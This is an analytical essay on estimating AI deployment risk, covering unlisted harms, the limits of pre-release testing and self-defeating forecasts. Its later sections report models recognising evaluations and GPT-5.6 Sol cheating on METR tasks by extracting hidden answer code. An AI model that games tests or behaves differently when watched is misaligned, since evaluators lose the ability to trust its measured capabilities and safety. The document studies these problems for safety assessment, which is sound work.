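Whether Derbyshire is right depends on the chance of any serious incident. Suppose the assessors had put that at 10% for the year, which makes the chance of theft 0.8%. If they keep their estimates for theft and the other named harms unchanged, adding the new harm raises the chance of an incident to about 10.9%. Theft's share falls from 8% to 7.3%, but the total is larger, so the chance of theft is still 0.8%. The added probability comes from the 90% they had given to a year without a serious incident, which was too high. The smaller share for theft is correct, and showing policymakers the 0.8% alongside it would address his worry.

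Theft does become less likely if the 10% has a firm, independent basis, for example if the developer has counted incidents of every kind across many similar releases. The new harm must then account for some incidents that the assessors had expected from other causes, so they are right to lower the probabilities of those causes. Neither case shows a defect in how probability treats the named harms. The more serious problem is the original 90%, because the assessors had been too confident of a year without incidents and couldn't have known by how much.

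### The yellow ball

Derbyshire also argues that the standard way of learning from evidence fails when new possibilities appear, and borrows an example from Feduzi and Runde. A woman draws balls from an urn to estimate the proportion that are red. She believes the urn holds only red and black balls, and for a while she draws only those colors, but then she draws a yellow ball.

The standard method is Bayesian updating, which replaces the old probability of a hypothesis with its probability given the new evidence:

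$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{hypothesis and evidence})}{P(\text{evidence})}$$

If she had given yellow a probability of zero, she would now have to divide zero by zero. If she had never thought of yellow, she would have no probability to put into the formula. Feduzi and Runde conclude that a Bayesian would "grind to a halt". She would have to begin again with a new set of possibilities and new starting probabilities, and do the same whenever another unexpected colour turned up.

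The best-known precaution is Cromwell's rule, which forbids assigning a probability of exactly zero or one to anything that isn't a matter of logic. The British statistician Dennis Lindley named it after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

Suppose she follows it by starting as though she had already seen ten balls: five red, four black and one of some other colour. She then makes ten draws, putting the ball back each time, and gets six red, three black and one yellow. Adding the real draws to the imaginary ones gives 11 red, 7 black and 2 others out of 20. She can still update her estimates, and now expects red 55% of the time, black 35% and some other colour 10%.

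She has a problem only when she wants a probability for yellow in particular. One of the two "other" balls is the yellow one she drew. She could count the imaginary one as yellow too or keep it for colours she hasn't seen, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing. Her choice of one imaginary ball in ten was also arbitrary, since Cromwell's rule requires a residual above zero but doesn't specify its size.

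The rule also helps only with the kind of surprise she has allowed for. "Some other colour" doesn't cover being stung by a wasp when she reaches into the urn. Assessors who had set aside a probability of 0.02 for "some other attack" would have been just as unprepared for a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

Feduzi and Runde are right that Bayes' rule can't add yellow to a set of possibilities that left it out. But this is less of a problem than they make it sound. She still has her record of the draws and can use it to update new starting probabilities. The greater danger is that she will choose those probabilities after seeing the draws and could make them fit what she saw.

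### Which old beliefs to keep

Anyone who starts again has to decide how much to carry over. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they call reverse Bayesianism. When people become aware of new possibilities, they should keep the ratios between the probabilities they already had. For two old outcomes *A* and *B* that exclude each other, with *P* for the probabilities before and *P*<sup>+</sup> for those after:

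$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

Cutting the named harms in proportion follows this rule. Accidental damage was twice as likely as misuse by an insider before the reviewer spoke up, and it still is. People seem to revise their beliefs in roughly this way. *Reverse Bayesianism* reports two pre-registered experiments with unforeseen events and no systematic departures from the rule. However, when participants had no good reason to foresee an unknown event, they didn't seem to set aside any probability for one.

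The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can't hold in general. In one example, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with ordinary friendship, so the ratio of their probabilities has changed, and that change isn't irrational.

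The assessors could be in the same position. Once they realise that unrepaired flaws will pile up, they may also see that an insider will have more flaws to sell, and so raise their estimate of the risk of misuse relative to that of accidental damage.

A defender of the rule could split the surprise-party example into two steps. You first become aware of the party, without changing any ratio, and then revise your beliefs because of it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because you have received no new evidence since you heard the suggestion, so nothing prompts the later revision.

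Awareness can also grow when someone divides a possibility she already had. In another of their examples, a cinema-goer expects a foreign film to be either a thriller or a comedy. She may realise that it could be a drama, which adds an outcome, or that the language could be easy or hard to follow, which divides the outcomes she already had. If she expects easy language and associates it with thrillers, she will think a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than she did before. Risk assessors routinely divide outcomes this way, for instance when they split insider misuse into selling access and copying the model.

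A weaker rule would keep the old probabilities fixed only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule fails when someone divides an existing outcome into several, and they leave open whether it holds when someone adds a new one. In their view, a new possibility changes how a person understands the old ones, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. Reverse Bayesianism works when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, which the assessor has to judge.

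They also have doubts about the residual, "anything else". To make sense of it, a person would need some idea of the whole set from which she is subtracting the named outcomes, and she can't have that if she can't conceive of part of the set. They accept that people can hold beliefs about such vague propositions, and deny only that rationality clearly requires them to.

Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a more general rule for cases where becoming aware of something also brings information about probabilities. This seems closer to the surprise party example. But like reverse Bayesianism, it is a rule for revising beliefs after the surprise, so an assessor can't use it to decide beforehand how much probability to reserve for unlisted harms.

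### How people fill in "anything else"

When people judge how much probability to reserve for unlisted possibilities, they tend to reserve too little. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch was the cause, and on average they gave 7.8% to the seventh.

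Other participants saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those branches a combined 39%, so the catch-all should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Another group saw a version without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and gave the catch-all 23% when it should have been 61%. Participants assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake.

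Some participants may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. A manager reading a risk table probably makes the same assumption, which is less reasonable if the technology is new.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people's judgements depend on how someone describes an event. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of support, *s*, and the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is *A*'s share of the support:

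$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

People tend to judge an event more likely when its description is broken into parts, because the parts remind them of things that the general phrase didn't. Tversky and Koehler tested this on 120 Stanford students, asking some of them to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% as a single category and 53% in parts.

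"Anything else" is among the vaguest descriptions, so the theory predicts that people will underestimate how likely it is. Breaking it into parts would raise the estimate but wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths at the time were from natural causes, so the students' estimates became more accurate when natural causes were split up and less accurate when unnatural causes were.

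Both experiments also dealt with causes that people could have named. Fischhoff and his colleagues knew what the catch-all should have been because another group had seen the full diagram, but nobody has such a diagram of the ways an AI model can do harm. The experiments are a good reason to suspect that a residual of 0.02 is too low, but we can't get a better number from them.

### When the assessment itself is wrong

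Assessors can also make mistakes about the harms they did list. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is unsound, and that the catastrophe then has a 1% chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a million to the total risk. The case where it is unsound contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the chance of an unsound argument.

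One in a thousand isn't a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because of its background theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. If each of these has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about a three in a thousand chance of being wrong.

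Even simple calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

A model can be wrong because it omits a scenario, so an assessor who has already included a residual for unlisted scenarios should avoid counting the same danger twice. But the formula also covers other errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in a known scenario.

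Ord and colleagues argue that if an estimate of one in a million is mistaken, it is more likely to be too low than too high, because nearly every alternative is higher. For estimates in the middle of the range, they accept that a mistake could just as well go either way. They also accept that no argument is certain to be sound, and recommend making a second, independent one. If two teams each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. A second AI risk team would help much less if it worked from the same scenarios and benchmarks as the first, because both could make the same mistakes.

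The correction is largest in relative terms when the original estimate is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing risks in public, observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Adding one in a hundred thousand to the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for 2030 would produce 0.301%. But a one in a thousand chance of being unsound is much too low for a forecast that rests on judgement. If the experts' reasoning had an even chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe had a 1% chance in that case, the total would be 0.65%. If the catastrophe had a 0.1% chance in that case, the total would fall to 0.2%.

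The formula matters most when a developer claims that a model is extremely safe. Suppose the developer says the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million, and that chance is again 1% if the developer's argument is unsound. The developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure of its argument, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake would by itself add a one in a million chance of catastrophe. SaferAI doesn't claim to be that certain about its cyber models, and nobody else could.

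## What tests before release can show about use after release

A developer that claims a one in a million chance of catastrophe needs evidence, and much of that evidence will come from tests. Suppose testers put the flaw-finding model through 3,000 conversations typical of its expected users, and nothing goes wrong. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, it could still fail thousands of times a day.

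### What a clean run of tests shows

If a model fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual way to set an upper bound is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

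The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but nobody can tell that from the tests. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, then fail about ten times a day after release. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million tests without a failure, as many as the conversations the public would have in three days. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure rate could produce many failures.

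Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, openly available models. With the randomness turned off and one answer taken per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Testing many requests once each can therefore miss failures that a persistent user would find.

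### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing would show that a program met a standard as strict as aviation's one failure in a billion hours. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. If the program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

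$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without one. A 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to 114 years. For 95% confidence instead of 50%, the test would have to be 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover.

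Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns too. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the rest take longer to find. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires running the program for a long time again. The same problem arises when an AI developer retrains a model after finding a failure, because the earlier tests without failures were of a different model.

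An observer who starts with more confidence can reach a stronger conclusion, but that confidence needs a basis. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure essentially has to believe that figure before testing. A developer's record helps only a little. If all ten earlier products met the standard and the next is of the same kind, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will too. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't, and a new AI model may differ from its predecessors in the abilities that matter.

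This is a limit on what people can learn from watching a program run, so better statistics won't remove it. The telephone switches that Littlewood and Strigini mention reached very high reliability, but people knew this only after years of use. The later international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

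### Extrapolating to the worst query

Researchers can go further if they record how close each test came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to that query with the behaviour they are worried about. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a simple pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, then:

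$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers fit the constants *c* and *k* to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend the curve.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries causes a failure once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 causes one once in 10,000. As powers of ten, these rates are 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup>, so ten times as many queries shrank the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who tried each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

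Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

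Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't count the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller trial with full answers, the researchers predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their largest test covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the sample. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the curve holds that far.

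Angell and colleagues later estimated how often a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one exact sentence. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. If 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is on average a thousand times less likely to give those answers, the estimate for the original is 1 in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

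They also found that harmless-looking rewordings could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one model, Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% after another AI model reworded the question. The estimates still forecast the worst case well among queries the team had set aside. However, the team had split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests at random, so nearly every query set aside was another wording of a request already in the sample.

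*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders who can't see inside a model can estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. If a tenth of prompts produce an unusually long answer, a tenth of those produce a much longer one, and so on for four steps, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers could make such estimates with as few as 200 queries. But they generate their prompts from a mathematical formula, and they warn that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't show how often failures will happen in real use.

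### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

All of these methods need someone to have named the failure first. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, deals with kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the size of the sample:

$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{sample size}}$$

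Suppose auditors read 10,000 transcripts and find 12 kinds of failure that each appear in only one transcript. If they had set aside one transcript at random, the chance that it contained a kind of failure missing from all the others would have been 12 in 10,000. The chance that the next transcript contains a kind of failure they haven't seen is about the same, 0.12%. At ten million conversations a day, about 12,000 a day would contain such a failure.

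This estimates part of the residual, "anything else", even though no list of harms is complete. The estimate has a better basis than the 0.02 that the assessors chose for their residual, but it covers only what a larger sample of the same transcripts would contain. It also does not measure how serious the new failures would be, since the 12 might all be odd formatting and the next one might be a leaked password.

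The estimate depends on how the auditors sort what they find. If they treat "invents a source" and "invents a quotation" as separate kinds of failure, they will probably count more kinds that appear only once. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for any finite sample. The count also leaves out any failure the auditors don't recognise.

### When use stops resembling the tests

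The 3/*n* bound, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the extrapolations and the Good–Turing estimate all assume that later use resembles the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative and that different users can find the same program more or less reliable.

One way to get representative tests is to reuse real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. When a kind of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tested using prompts that had caused trouble before, the new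 method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests built from those prompts.

The forecasts of actual rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the method did better in only 11 of 20 categories than an assumption that nothing would change. Its worst error was on cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. At ten million conversations a day, the predicted rate would mean 170 cases a day and the real rate 3,520.

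Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, rather than from changes in how people used ChatGPT. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Forecasts based on conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still useful, with an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent conversations. So ordinary changes in chatbot use from one model to the next seem manageable. But the main study left out business accounts, coding tools, conversations with attached files and access through other companies' software. Williams and colleagues also warn against applying the result to a sudden jump in what a model can do.

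A release can bring such a jump. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and on the tools and other systems they connect to it. Tools are also hard to test realistically. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict. If they use imitations, the results depend on how good the imitations are. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and with enough background information, an AI judge could barely tell the imitations from real responses. But they had records of the original sessions to work from, and no such records exist for a tool that hasn't been built yet.

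Other AI agents add more combinations. A model that behaves well alone may receive instructions from another model, or pass its mistakes on to thousands of copies. Testing one conversation at a time can't show how often either will happen.

Deliberate misuse is probably the hardest case, because attackers look for inputs the tests missed. Suppose a request that gets around the model's refusals appears by chance once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. If someone posts it on a forum and 5,000 people copy it the next day, it becomes 5,000 times as common even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues left this problem to later work, since they assumed test queries and real queries come from the same source.

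### Models that recognise a test

The model can also behave differently in a test than in use. If it can tell that it is being tested, a test that finds no problems may show only how it behaves when tested, and more tests of the same kind won't fix that.

Recent models can often distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from several kinds of standard test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. These results show that the tests look different from real use, but not that GPT-5.2 detected the difference while working or changed its behaviour.

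The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of tests for deception and cheating, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Rates in the researchers' simulated conversations were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure. The researchers also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the simulated conversations. These findings rely on readable reasoning, and a later model might recognise a test without writing about it.

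METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, also saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about the test environment during an evaluation in June 2026. The model showed some fairly open misbehaviour, including cheating. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, but said a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

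### One evaluation, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

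GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
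| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 50 hours, the model would have been below it with cheating counted as failure, and above it with cheating counted as success or left out.

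METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A developer that planned to rely on the time horizon alone would have had to choose a scoring rule, preferably before anyone knew the results.

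### What a test can establish

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. The flaw-finding model produced working attacks on 70 of 100 test programs. If those programs are a fair sample of similar ones, its true success rate is probably between 60% and 79%, which is above the developer's 50% threshold. Even if they aren't, the model still wrote 70 working attacks. As long as the testers have checked that the attacks are real and that the model didn't copy the answers, that finding will remain true even if the users or tools change later.

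A score of zero would be weaker evidence, because the testers might have prompted the model badly or given it the wrong tools, or the model might have held back because it recognised the test. A developer can reduce these doubts by having skilled testers try hard to elicit the ability. But even if those testers failed 100 times, their success rate with similar programs could still be as high as about 3%, and the result would put no upper limit on the success rate of people with better methods.

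Tests can also find particular faults in time to fix them. Williams and colleagues found, in hindsight, that an automated check of their simulated conversations would have caught the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. That fault was fairly common, and the same check would probably have missed one that occurs once in ten million conversations. A developer may learn of such a rare fault only from real use, which is one reason to release a model in stages.

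## When acting on a forecast makes the forecast wrong

Publishing a forecast about a model can change what people do with the model, whereas testing the model doesn't change how often it fails. If a developer reads that a full release would be dangerous and restricts access, the danger may never appear, and the forecast will look like a false alarm. This effect is called recursion, and it can make a forecast wrong even when the forecaster knows exactly how everyone will respond.

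### Guessing what other people will guess

Derbyshire explains recursion with a competition that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. An entrant's own taste is little use to her, because she has to guess what the others will choose while they make the same kind of guess about everyone else. Keynes wrote of people carrying this reasoning to "fourth, fifth and higher degrees".

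Derbyshire traces this idea to Knight's "twofold inference", although Knight wasn't writing about other people's guesses when he introduced that phrase. Knight comes closer to Keynes later in the same chapter, where he lists what people have to assume about the world to act intelligently, including that other people are conscious. He says we predict what someone will do from the lines around her mouth or a twinkle in her eye, by imagining what is going on in her mind. Knight calls this "sympathetic introspection", but he doesn't go on to discuss other people's guesses about our thoughts.

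In Keynes's contest, any face can become a popular choice if enough entrants expect it to, so a trusted forecast of the most popular faces would tend to come true. A trusted forecast of harm is often less likely to come true, because people who believe it take precautions.

Both cases assume that we know roughly how people will react. Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives a reason why we often won't. He calls it "Shackle–Popper indeterminism", after Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper, who developed the idea separately. What people do depends on what they know. Some of what they will know tomorrow hasn't been discovered yet, so nobody can entirely predict today what they will do tomorrow. Ben-Haim adds that some patterns of future behaviour don't exist yet, because they depend on discoveries that people haven't made.

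Ben-Haim's argument that some behaviour is unpredictable seems right, but it doesn't show how much is. For example, a forecaster can't know which software flaw criminals will discover next month, but she can be fairly sure that they will discover one and try to make money from it.

An unknown reaction is an obvious problem for a forecaster. It is less obvious that a known one can be a problem too.

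### A forecast that can't come true

Take the flaw-finding model again, with new invented numbers. The chance of a serious incident within a year is 8% under full release and 1% under restricted release. The developer has promised to restrict the release if the published forecast is 5% or more. The forecaster knows all of this and has to publish one number.

If she publishes 8%, the developer restricts access and the risk is 1%. If she anticipates this and publishes 1%, the developer releases the model fully and the risk is 8%. Forecasts in between are also wrong, because any forecast of 5% or more leads to a risk of 1% and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 8%. She can't publish a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that still comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

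She already has all the relevant information, so more research wouldn't help, but she can still choose the forecast with the smaller error. A forecast of 4.9% misses the true risk by 3.1 percentage points, while a forecast of 5% misses it by 4. If her employer judged her only on how close she came to the true risk, she should publish 4.9%, even though that would leave the public with a risk of 8%.

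Now suppose the developer responds gradually. Instead of choosing between two options, it limits access a little more for each rise in the forecast. For a published forecast of *p* per cent, between 0 and 8, the resulting risk in per cent is:

$$f(p) = 8 - 0.875p$$

A forecast comes true if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 8/1.875, or about 4.27%.

| Published forecast | Resulting risk, hard threshold | Resulting risk, gradual response |
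|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7.1% |
| 3% | 8% | 5.4% |
| About 4.27% | 8% | About 4.27% |
| 5% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 8% | 1% | 1% |

The gradual response produces the same risk as the hard threshold at both ends, but it also produces every value in between, and one of those values matches the forecast.

### The theorem of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that the public's reactions don't rule out accurate public forecasts in the social sciences. Many people had thought they did, because each time the forecaster allowed for the public's reaction, the public would react to the new forecast, and so on without end. The economist Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts the same year. When a philosopher later raised the objection about endless reactions again, Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had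 misunderstood their theorem.

When the forecast is a single number, a graph shows why the theorem works. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting risk, both from 0% to 100%. A forecast comes true where the resulting risk equals it, which is on the diagonal line. Because the risk can't be below 0% or above 100%, its curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the risk changes continuously with the forecast, the curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts that contain several numbers, the 1954 proofs use a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

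The hard threshold breaks the continuity condition. The curve stays at 8% until the forecast reaches 5%, then drops straight to 1%, going from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Real decisions often look like this because a developer usually has a few separate options, such as launching a product or not. A firm threshold is also easier for outsiders to check than a promise to be somewhat more careful.

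The problem arises when a developer bases a decision on a forecast of what will happen after that decision. A threshold set on a test score avoids this problem, because the score stays the same whatever the developer decides.

Uncertainty about the threshold can smooth out the jump. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the developer's limit lies between 4% and 6%, with every value equally likely. A forecast of about 4.9% then has a 44% chance of triggering restrictions. From her point of view, the overall risk is 44% of 1% plus 56% of 8%, or about 4.9%, so her forecast is self-consistent. But once the developer decides, the risk is either 1% or 8%, so her forecast would be wrong in every individual case even though it would be right on average over many such cases.

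The theorem also proves less than a regulator might want. A self-consistent forecast may exist without anyone knowing how to find it, and there may be several, as in Keynes's contest. The outcome it predicts may not be good either, since the 4.27% risk in the gradual example is more than four times the risk of a restricted release. The continuity condition can also fail even where nobody has set a threshold. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

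### When repeated forecasts settle down

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula for the developer's response could publish a forecast, measure the resulting risk, publish that figure next, and repeat. Machine-learning engineers do something similar whenever they retrain a model on data that its predictions have affected. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this process converges.

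"Performative Prediction" calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its main example is a bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's data then seem to confirm the prediction.

In their notation, *θ* stands for the prediction rule, *D*(*θ*) for the pattern of outcomes that follows from using it, and *ℓ* for the loss, a penalty for inaccurate predictions. A rule is stable if it has the smallest expected loss on the outcomes that it produces itself:

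$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable rule would not change if it were retrained on the outcomes that follow from its use. When the rule is a single published probability and the loss is squared error, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable rule if the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the prediction:

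$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here *ε* is the most that the outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the prediction. Roughly, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and *β* limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1.

The gradual example meets this condition, because each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by 0.875 points. If the forecaster starts at 8%, her later forecasts are 1%, 7.1%, 1.8%, 6.5% and 2.4%. These are alternately too low and too high, but each miss is an eighth smaller than the last.

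She needs 16 rounds to get within half a percentage point of 4.27%. If each round takes a year, the model will be obsolete long before her forecasts settle. The calculation also assumes she can measure the risk exactly, but one release in one year gives her a single yes-or-no outcome. Perdomo and colleagues have a separate guarantee for limited samples, but it requires *ε* to be below 0.5, and the gradual example doesn't meet that condition.

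A steeper response can prevent the forecasts from settling even when a self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose the risk stays at 8% for forecasts up to 3%, falls steadily to 1% at a forecast of 7%, and stays there. The self-consistent forecast is about 4.8%. Between 3% and 7%, each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by 1.75 points, so the misses grow. Starting from 5%, the forecasts go to 4.5%, 5.4%, 3.8%, 6.5% and 1.8%, then keep alternating between 8% and 1%. The hard threshold produces the same alternation from the first round. Perdomo and colleagues describe an almost identical case with no stable point, where the predictions switch endlessly between 0 and 1.

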